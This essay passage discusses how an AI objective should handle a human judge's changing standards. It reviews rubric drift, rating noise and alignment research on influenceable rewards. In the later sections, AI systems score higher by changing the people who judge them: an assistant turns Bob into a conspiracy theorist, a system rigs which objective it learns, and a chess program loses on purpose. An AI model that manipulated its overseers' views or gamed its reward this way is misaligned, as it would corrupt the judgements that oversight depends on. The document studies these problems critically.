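The version without the anchor did almost as well as the full one on HealthBench but fell below the original model on everything else. A publisher who looked only at HealthBench would have concluded that the anchor hardly mattered. Some of the fall came before the researchers used any rubrics, when training on sample answers lowered the model's FollowBench score to 38.8. Each result comes from a single run.

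Guan and colleagues compared their system with and without the frozen checker. Three people with experience of medical rubrics examined the criteria the system had accumulated for 20 questions. Without the checker, 75 of 192 criteria (39%) were invalid, mostly because they conflicted with the facts, duplicated other criteria or imposed arbitrary demands about style or length. With the checker, 8 of 157 (5%) were invalid. Removing the checker lowered the model's score on HealthBench by only 2 points, but lowered its score on another medical test by 6, to below where it was before training.

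These anchors keep out nonsense but can also preserve old mistakes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric on questions where the rubric gives varied answers nearly the same score. The method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between them without reversing their order. If the old rubric had no fault criterion and scored the padded answer above the plain one, a new rubric that restored the criterion would be penalised for reversing the order. A frozen checker has the same weakness if the original model shares the rubric's blind spot.

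It may be better to judge a new criterion by the answers it leads to than by its wording. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, generate an answer that meets the criterion, make the smallest edit that causes it to fail the criterion, and have a model choose the better version. To test this, they added plausible but harmful criteria to good rubrics. On HealthBench, one model identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the rubrics' text and 91% from the answers.

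Editing an answer to break a criterion can make it worse for unrelated reasons, so Yang and colleagues add a second comparison. They generate the best answer they can while ignoring the criterion, then edit it to comply. One example is a question about which of three numbers is prime, with the criterion "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." Deleting both steps from a good answer leaves it with no justification, which makes the criterion look useful. But a one-step answer can point out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and adding a second step doesn't improve it. The method accepts a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons.

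Yang and colleagues have a model choose, but the editor could choose instead. Twenty proposed criteria would need only forty comparisons, and the editor wouldn't have to explain any of the choices. But each pair tests a criterion on only one answer, so the editor would also need to read some of the answers that score highest after the system has optimised against the whole rubric. Reading them may change the editor's standard.

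## Telling a changed standard from noise

Suppose the editor accepted a draft about dreams in March and rejects the same draft in September. The publisher built f from the March verdicts, and whether to rebuild it depends on why the editor's verdict changed.

The editor may have learned a new fact about the draft, for example that it describes an experiment that never took place. The standard hasn't changed in that case, and f is still right as long as the grader learns the fact too. Or the editor may now give honesty more weight, have raised the level that counts as good enough, or have started to care about something new, such as whether a draft is condescending. Then the standard has changed, so f must change too. The editor may also be inconsistent, and might accept the draft again next week.

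A single reversed verdict fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, the builder needs to look at many verdicts together.

| What changed | What the builder should observe |
|---|---|
| A fact about the answer | Verdicts change only on answers that the fact affects. A judge who hasn't heard the fact still gives the old verdict. |
| The weights | Marks on each criterion stay the same, but the winner changes in some pairs where each answer is better at something. An answer that beats another on every criterion still wins. |
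| The pass level | The ranking stays the same, and borderline answers all move in one direction, such as from pass to fail. |
| The set of criteria | Verdicts change on answers that share a feature no existing criterion covers. Two answers that differ only in that feature used to tie, and now one wins. |
| Nothing (random inconsistency) | Verdicts change in both directions, mostly on close cases, and they also change when the judge repeats a judgement on the same day. |

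Comparisons between answers can't reveal a new pass level, because moving it doesn't change the ranking. Accept-or-reject verdicts can, but a higher pass level may look the same as more weight on a criterion that most drafts do badly on. So the builder should collect both kinds of judgement, and preferably marks on each criterion too.

Health researchers have a similar problem, because people with life-threatening diseases sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or improving. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) reviews explanations in which the patient's way of answering has changed. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after having a kidney stone, because they now know what 10 feels like. After a car crash, friendships may come to matter more to a person's quality of life than physical fitness.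 Someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health. These three changes correspond roughly to a new pass level, new weights and a new criterion.

In 1979 George Howard and colleagues tried to correct for such changes with a "then-test", which asked people after a course to rate their earlier selves again. They had found that people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although in interviews people said the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what people meant by "dogmatic". The then-test relies on memory, however, and someone who expects to have improved may remember their old self as worse than it was. The magazine doesn't have this difficulty, because the March draft is still on file and the editor can read it again.

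### Finding criteria by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models try to write down a standard. A model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks for its output. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each. The participants marked some of the model's outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with their marks.

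The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by marking. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they effectively lowered the pass level on this criterion by accepting outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

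Another participant had a rule against hashtags, then noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" while others dropped the "#" from similar hashtags and listed "Nike". The participant hadn't considered whether the second version was acceptable, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participant seems to have been clarifying a vague rule for a case that hadn't come up before, rather than changing their mind.

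Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that existing law doesn't answer. Their study is too small and short to show whether they are right. It also had no hidden repeats of the same output, so it can't show how many of the revised marks were only inconsistency. Still, inconsistency wouldn't lead people to write new criteria and explain why they were needed.

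Consistent marks can be misleading too. One participant twice marked an output as bad while believing it was fine, to match earlier marks. A builder who looked only at the record would have concluded that the standard was stable.

### Drift or overfitting

A criterion that someone discovers by reading outputs may be one they always cared about without knowing it, or it may be an accident of the outputs they happened to read. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether criteria drift is a kind of overfitting, in which a learner picks up the peculiarities of its examples and does badly on new ones.

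Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten non-experts wrote criteria for three tasks each, such as giving advice on weight loss. They first worked from the task description alone, then read three answers by different language models and added or revised criteria.

Some of the additions clearly drew on existing knowledge. One dietitian saw an answer recommending diets they considered harmful and added a criterion excluding those diets by name. The dietitian had presumably disapproved of them all along but hadn't thought to say so, like the editor who never wrote a rule against mocking children.

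Other additions seem to have come from the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. They also began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that contained them. The criteria of experts, non-experts and language models became more alike at this stage, often because they were all describing features of the same three answers.

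Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was overfitting. One way to find out would be to show half the dietitians answers with bulleted lists and the other half answers without them. If only the first group asked for lists, the criterion would have come from the sample. It could still be a good criterion, since a good example can teach people something. The next step would be to show the first group new answers and see whether they still preferred the ones with lists.

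Reading more answers doesn't necessarily improve a standard. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated AI answers over three rounds. Their judgements drifted, and they merged separate criteria into a few intuitive ones. They also tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant or credible.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, then review the outputs slowly for errors and omissions instead of scoring them quickly. This seems sensible mainly because it leaves a record. If the editor lists their criteria before reading the drafts, the builder can see which ones came later and test those more carefully.

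### The same idea, rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used hidden repeats. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. Each time, a researcher saw six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from someone else's published paper. The control idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that one idea would come back. They rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

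The overall marks for the control idea had a test-retest reliability of 0.586, on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same mark twice. One researcher's mark had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be 95% confident that the change was more than noise. If the editor were equally inconsistent, the publisher couldn't conclude that the editor's standard had changed just because a draft's mark fell from 8 to 4. Ratings of clarity were among the least reliable, at 0.28 on a related measure, compared with 0.60 for originality.

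The researchers' weights seemed more stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall mark and found no significant change between the two occasions. The change in one weight came fairly close to significance, though, so this doesn't prove that the weights stayed the same. Everyone also filled in the same eight scales both times, which left little chance for new criteria to appear.

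Between the two occasions, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings. They then had it choose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. The new selections scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the rating of the unaltered control idea rose by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control idea left a decline of about 0.15 points. On average, nearly three of the six ideas were in both selections. When the team left those out, the same subtraction also removed most of the gain, reducing it from 0.57 to 0.12.

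The evidence that standards drifted is weak, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they did and that the gains from matching the first ratings were transient. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (P = 0.121; 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and only some ways of removing outliers made it significant. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven of their ideas twice, and their marks rose by only 0.13, which was not significant either. With ratings this noisy, a study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.44. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that researchers' ratings are unreliable than that their standards moved in any direction.

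The corrected figure has the same problem. Each researcher rated only one control idea, so subtracting the change in that idea's rating also adds its noise. The confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which is compatible with both a real improvement of 0.29 and a real decline. It is therefore more accurate to say that the study found no clear gain than that its gain vanished. The control idea was still worth including, because without it the team might well have reported the 0.29 as progress.

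### Changes to follow and changes to ignore

Repeating more items gives a better idea of how inconsistent each person is. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

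When people faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were more consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other than when the features were more evenly divided. At these rates, many verdicts would change even if nobody's standard did. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time has a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of giving different answers on two occasions.

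Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how closely the models from different sessions agreed. They split people at the median on each of the two measures of stability, giving four groups.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

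A model fitted to 60 noisy choices will differ from session to session even if the person's weights are constant, so an unstable model doesn't by itself show that the weights changed. People with unstable answers did tend to have unstable models, which is consistent with noise. A better sign of real change is that agreement between the models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which constant noise wouldn't explain.

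Inconsistency also limited how well a machine could learn from these people. One type of model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For people unstable on both, predictions also tended to get worse the more choices they had made since the training data.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from further thought or from adopting a new value, and ignore those that come from tiredness or a lapse of attention. But both kinds of change can produce identical choices. People who gave stable answers gradually relied on fewer of the eight features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired of reading the descriptions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices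 alone and also need people's reasons. Researchers could also have people repeat the choices after a rest. If people went back to using more features, tiredness would be the more likely explanation.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a good answer shows that the judges have made a mistake. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and tested AI agents on them. Experts supplied each problem with a solution, and the agents had to produce a matching final answer, usually a number. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web.

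At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When the researchers examined those problems closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers were right in every case.

The verdicts on those answers changed from wrong to right, but the standard was always that an answer should be correct. The answer key was a proxy for correctness, and the experts could establish that the key was wrong by redoing the calculation, so they didn't have to decide whether the agent's answer merely seemed convincing.

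Chandra and colleagues made a different kind of change to two other problems. After the final runs, they noticed that the wording hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted the agents' choices. That was fair, because a solver can't follow a convention that nobody has stated. But if graders keep expanding an answer key to fit the answers they receive, they could soon accept wrong ones, so each addition needs a justification that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a gap in the question.

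The magazine's equivalent is an answer that an expert reader finds excellent but that scores badly on the rubric. The builder should then check the rubric and the facts behind it as well as the answer. Checking a few answers that agree with the key is also worthwhile, because an agent and an expert can make the same mistake, which a search for disagreements would miss.

### What to do before updating the objective

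The builder can combine these checks into a routine. Because some methods already revise rubrics automatically during training, it is best to start the routine before the standard shows any sign of change.

1. **Repeat control items.** Every month, the builder mixes some old drafts into the editor's ordinary work without identifying them. Half should be drafts the editor once accepted and half drafts the editor rejected. If all of them were accepted the first time, random inconsistency could only turn acceptances into rejections, and the editor would appear to be getting stricter. It also helps to include a few items with an obvious verdict. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar pairs of AI responses were, included some identical pairs to catch inattentive judges. These received the top similarity mark in 46 of 48 judgements.

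2. **Record reasons.** The editor gives a short reason with each verdict, before seeing the old one. Reasons can separate a new fact from a new criterion when the verdicts look the same, but they aren't conclusive. In one of the studies that *Response shifting*, a review of interviews with patients, brings together, many patients said very little or used different words for the same problem at different times. If the editor starts to complain that drafts are "cold" instead of "dull", the builder should find a draft that is one but not the other and ask about that.

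3. **Re-grade old answers.** If the editor proposes a new criterion, the builder scores the same stored drafts with the old rubric and the new one, and the editor reads the drafts whose verdicts differ. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives its automatic reviewer a useful warning about this step, which is that a changed verdict doesn't by itself show that the revision works. The new rubric has to catch the fault that prompted it without rejecting good answers.

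4. **Estimate the noise.** The editor judges some drafts twice within a few days, when the standard is unlikely to have changed. Later changes count as evidence of a new standard only if they exceed this level. Model graders need the same treatment, and *RubricCraft* (2026) has its grader score the same outputs three times and reports how often the verdicts flip.

The builder can't safely reuse a noise estimate from another project. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models on the clearer preferences alone. This made the test less noisy but excluded close cases, where a small change in the standard would show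 first.

Suppose the editor judges 20 drafts twice in one week and changes 3 verdicts, or 15%. Six months later, the editor judges them again and changes 8. If the true rate of random changes is 15%, 8 or more changes would occur less than 1% of the time, which is strong evidence that the changes aren't just random. But 3 changes out of 20 could easily come from a true rate of 25%, and at that rate 8 or more changes would occur about 10% of the time. The builder should therefore have the editor judge more drafts twice before rebuilding f.

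The direction of the changes also helps separate a changed standard from noise. If the 20 drafts include equal numbers of old acceptances and old rejections, random inconsistency should produce changes both ways. If all 8 changes are from acceptance to rejection, the editor has probably become stricter, either overall or about something those drafts have in common. Asking the editor to compare pairs of drafts can then show which. If the editor still ranks them in the same order, the builder only needs to raise the pass level. If the editor now prefers drafts that admit uncertainty to livelier ones that used to rank higher, the builder needs to change the weights instead.

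## Choosing whose judgement counts when the standard changes

Suppose the builder has run these checks and the editor's standard really has changed. In March the editor liked lively drafts, and by September they prefer drafts that make clear what scientists don't know. The builder can measure both standards fairly well but still has to decide which one the system should maximise. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the choice depends on why the standards differ, so better measurement alone can't settle it.

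### One function for two standards

In one sense, an objective function can accommodate a changing standard. The builder can write f(x, s), where x is the answer and s is the editor's state of mind, including beliefs, tastes, mood and anything else that affects the marks. If draft B gets 8 in March and 5 in September, then f(B, March) = 8 and f(B, September) = 5. The two marks are formally consistent because they come from different states of mind.

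A ticket seller with such a price list only has to look at who is buying. The magazine's system has a harder task because its drafts influence the editor's next state of mind. It could earn high marks by writing better drafts or by making the editor mark more generously. For the standard to be normatively coherent as well, someone needs a good reason for saying which state of mind has authority.

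Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring a whole course of events, including the changes in the person, the problem can always be rewritten with a single fixed objective. This is done by including the full history in the description of the current situation. The result doesn't help anyone choose the rule.

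### Why it pays to change Bob's mind

Carroll and colleagues' model has five components: the possible situations, the person's possible states of mind, the actions the AI system can take, a transition rule, and a reward function for each state of mind. The transition rule gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action. Each reward function specifies how the person in that state of mind would score any action, including actions taken while they were in a different state of mind.

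A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. If some policy is best according to all of them, the system can follow that policy regardless of how the person's mind changes.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI assistant can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Bob scores each action as follows.

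| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but the Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them. No policy satisfies both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the assistant maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each action, starting from the original Bob.

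| Number of steps | Always leave him alone | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With one or two steps, the assistant does best by leaving Bob alone. With three or more, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist immediately, because his initial objection counts once and his approval counts at every later step. Switching between the two actions never does better.

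Even if the original Bob objected ten times as strongly, scoring the theories at −1,000, changing his mind would still score higher from 13 steps on. He could prevent this only by making his objection grow with the number of steps. But if the original Bob may exaggerate, so may the conspiracy theorist, and Carroll and colleagues note that the escalation would never end. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, where the change cannot be reversed. If the changed person would be more satisfied in the long run than the unchanged person could be, then maximising approval at the time favours the change, given enough steps.

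### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and two more of their examples help show what is wrong with them. In one, Derek longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate it. In the other, a website can show its users clickbait, which they enjoy at first but which later makes them distrust the site.

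| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | It favours changing Bob if there are at least three steps. |
| Final | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even with one step. |
| Initial | The person at the start | It can lock in a bad starting point, and it makes Derek an unhappy poet. |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't aim to improve on that development, and Derek still becomes a poet. |
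| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | It forbids good influence along with bad, and often leaves the system doing nothing. |
| Myopic | The person now, looking only one step ahead | It favours clickbait, because the harm comes later, and it makes the system less capable. |
| Privileged | One state of mind chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it can still push the person out of it, as with Derek. |
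| Unambiguously desirable | Every state of mind the person could reach | A single objection can rule out an action, so often only doing nothing is allowed. |

The last objective requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reachable state of mind. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on according to one state without being worse according to another. This protects Bob, but the assistant isn't much use if the requirement stops it from ever acting.

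The flawed objectives resemble ones already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final objective, and learning a reward model once and then optimising against it can resemble the initial objective.

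A ninth objective that used only the same information probably wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa while her AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants to be nudged every time. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the assistant should leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

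One could object that Bob's change depends on false beliefs and Diana's doesn't, an obvious difference that the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate such cases, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. Both points seem right. Checking whether a change depends on a false belief would help with Bob, but it wouldn't settle whether the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone.

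### An editor who learns about sleep

The editor's standard can change in the same way. Suppose the system can supply either honest drafts, which explain the gaps in the science, or overconfident ones like draft C. It supplies one kind for a whole year, and the editor learns about sleep mainly by reading them. The editor's marks out of ten might be:

| The editor | Honest drafts | Overconfident drafts |
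|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 6 | 7 |
| After a year of honest drafts | 8 | 2 |
| After a year of overconfident drafts | 3 | 9 |

Under the initial objective, the system chooses overconfident drafts, by 7 to 6. The magazine then permanently follows a standard that the editor held out of ignorance at the start of the year, even though a year of honest drafts would have corrected it. The result depends on the editor's initial standard, because if the first two marks were swapped, the same objective would protect the magazine from overconfident drafts.

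The final objective also leads the system to choose overconfident drafts, even though it seems to take account of what the editor learns. The editor's final mark is 8 after a year of honest drafts and 9 after a year of overconfident ones, because the misled editor is easier to please. Real learning may make this worse, because people who know a subject well often become more demanding. A system that maximises their final marks can then score higher by keeping them ignorant.

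The privileged objective gives the right result if the builder privileges the editor who has read the honest drafts. That choice is hard to justify without assuming that honest drafts are better, because the editor will feel better informed after a year of either honest or overconfident drafts. A sleep researcher can help by checking the editor's beliefs. If the honest drafts led to true beliefs and the overconfident ones to false beliefs, then on questions of accuracy the builder has good reason to trust the editor who read the honest drafts.

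This isn't a reason to trust the first editor about everything, because a year of reading about sleep research could make someone impatient with the simple explanations that newcomers need. The magazine might therefore let the informed editor judge accuracy, but test clarity on readers who know nothing about sleep. The model treats a state of mind as a single unit, but someone in that state can have authority on some questions and not others.

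### When people approve of being misled

Something like Bob's case occurs in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

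The researchers also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation had a moderate or severe potential for one of these harms. People who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations above average. Those who had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't fit their values gave ratings well below average. Some had sent personal messages the model wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

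The data can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Still, the contrast makes sense, because people can see when a message they sent has damaged a friendship but not when they have adopted a false belief. A person's later approval is therefore worth more when they have seen the consequences, and much less when the system has shaped the beliefs they judge by.

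### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, in which a system learns its objective while pursuing it. They defined a learning process as a rule that gives each possible objective a probability, based on everything the system has done and observed.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct objective depends only on facts about the world, so the system's actions can reveal it but can't change it. A process is riggable if the system's choice of policy can change which objective it should expect to learn on average, and unriggable otherwise.

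The paper's example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 points under the banker objective, and being a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor objective, so the child scores more by learning to want to be a banker. Whether this matters depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| They always agree, though the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact |
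| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing the parent |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |

In the third case, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so choosing a parent can't change the odds. But if the parents disagree, the choice still determines the career.

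An unriggable process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play White or Black, depending on a coin toss. It normally earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

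Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but each has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average objective after every history, provided one allows a large enough set of possible worlds. The system behaves identically under both. For the parents who answer independently, the counterpart can use strange objectives. If both would say "banker", the correct objective is 1.5 times the banker objective minus half the doctor objective, and the reverse if both would say "doctor". If they would disagree, it is half of each. Once the mother has said "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the two possibilities is exactly the banker objective. But neither parent ever recommended an objective that takes points off for medicine, so, as with f(x, s), nobody has a reason to adopt this solution even though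 it is formally correct.

Riggable learning can lead a system to score worse on every objective it might learn. Suppose the mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child a point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the score by a point under both the banker and doctor objectives. In a simulated version where both parents would say "doctor", the system asked neither and headed directly for the banker's money, because as long as it hadn't asked, it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be right.

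Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy is to tell a system to maximise the objective that people would have written if they had never switched it on. A system told to maximise whatever objective someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time could write the objective itself. Under the counterfactual instruction, the system can still tamper with the envelope, but it has no incentive to, because doing so no longer changes its objective.

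For the magazine, this would mean using the standard the editor would have had without reading any of the system's drafts. That prevents the system from training the editor to be easily pleased, but it also discards anything the editor learns from good drafts. The builder could instead choose a different counterfactual, such as the standard the editor would have after reading a list chosen by a sleep researcher. This allows for learning, but somebody must then justify the reading list, much as they would have to justify a privileged state of mind.

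Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This applies to any magazine whose editor can revise the rubric along the way. An easy precaution is to have someone other than the system choose the drafts the editor reads before each revision.

### Past and future selves

Philosophers discussed such changes well before AI researchers did. Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim tomorrow usually wants it only if they will still feel like swimming. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. For example, a young person may want to become a poet whether or not the ambition lasts.

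This creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks people should count their future desires because timing alone doesn't matter. By the same reasoning, past desires should count too. Yet few people of sixty feel they have a reason to write poems just because they wanted to at twenty.

Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does change his mind, it is far from obvious that she should follow his current wishes just because they are current.

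The builder can use the distinction by asking the editor in March which criteria should still apply if they change their mind. The editor might say that the 300-word limit should apply only while they think it suits readers, but that the magazine must never mock children, even if a later editor finds it funny. The editor in September may still disagree, but the builder would at least know which changes the editor was prepared to accept in March.

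People can't always say in advance how they would want to judge. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative, in that they both teach people something they couldn't have known otherwise and change what they care about. Having a first child is a standard example. Before the birth, the parents can't fully imagine their later point of view, and afterwards they judge the decision by preferences they gained from having the child. Learning about sleep is much less dramatic, but an editor who has never understood a subject may also find it hard to predict what they will want from an explanation once they do.

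Richard Pettigrew replied in 2019 that someone can still choose rationally by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. No single self then has complete control, but somebody must choose the weights, and that choice can determine the result. In Bob's case, suppose we score each outcome by the selves who would exist in it. If the assistant leaves him alone, there is only the original Bob, who gives each step 10. If it changes him, the original Bob gives each step −100 and the changed Bob gives it 100. When the original Bob has weight w, the average per step is −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w. The assistant should leave him alone only if w is greater than 0.45.

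The average also treats a point from one self as equal to a point from another. This is as questionable as adding marks for accuracy and clarity without a common scale. An intense convert, for example, may simply use more extreme numbers.

### Proposals from 2026

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, relate Pettigrew's view to personal assistants. They argue that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. In their simulations, the assistant keeps a model of the user's values. At each step, the model moves towards the user's current values, and the assistant's influence pulls those values back towards the model. When social conditions change suddenly, strong influence from the assistant traps the user in values that no longer suit them.

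Their solution is to weaken the pull while the user is adapting and to update the assistant's model faster. This works in the simulation only because the simulation defines the best values as those that suit current conditions, so in effect it uses a privileged standard that changes with those conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful from harmful change. If society were becoming more tolerant of human-rights abuses, for example, a strong attachment to older values might be good.

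*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will influence people's preferences and proposes limits on how they do it. One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that people looking back from their final state of mind would not much prefer events to have gone differently. Bob the conspiracy theorist easily passes this test, as does the editor who gives overconfident drafts 9 out of 10. Reflective endorsement therefore shares the main weakness of the final objective, which is that the system may have produced the views of the person judging it.

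Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran use a constraint called bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. In the magazine example, a year of honest drafts changes the editor's two marks by 2 and 5 points, or 7 in total, while a year of overconfident drafts changes them by 3 and 2, or 5. If the baseline is the editor's original marks and the limit is 6, the constraint prevents the system from educating the editor with honest drafts but allows it to mislead them with overconfident ones. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as the influence of a human tutor, but then the result depends largely on which tutor is chosen.

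Their constraint on epistemic integrity looks more useful. It forbids a system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that people's preferences depend on. That would rule out the overconfident drafts and probably protect Bob, while still allowing the editor to learn. Under two further constraints, the system should avoid creating conflict between people's short-term wants and deeper values, and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. None of the constraints covers an editor who learns nothing false but gradually comes to prefer lively drafts to thorough ones. Kanwal and Tran say that their list isn't uniquely correct and that using it requires further value judgements.

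Großmann (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values don't provide a unique, fixed target, because people disagree, their wishes are hard to infer and their values change. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it.

Großmann also objects to judging a system by standards that nobody held when it acted. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused serious harm, someone who looked only at consequences could call the invention misaligned, even if it matched everything people wanted at the time. Großmann therefore thinks people should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance.

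That is fair to the system, but a fixed target can also lock in a mistake, as the initial objective did for the editor. People can address both concerns by asking separately whether the system did what they asked and whether they should keep asking for it. In September, the editor can decide that the system followed the March standard perfectly and that the standard was poor.

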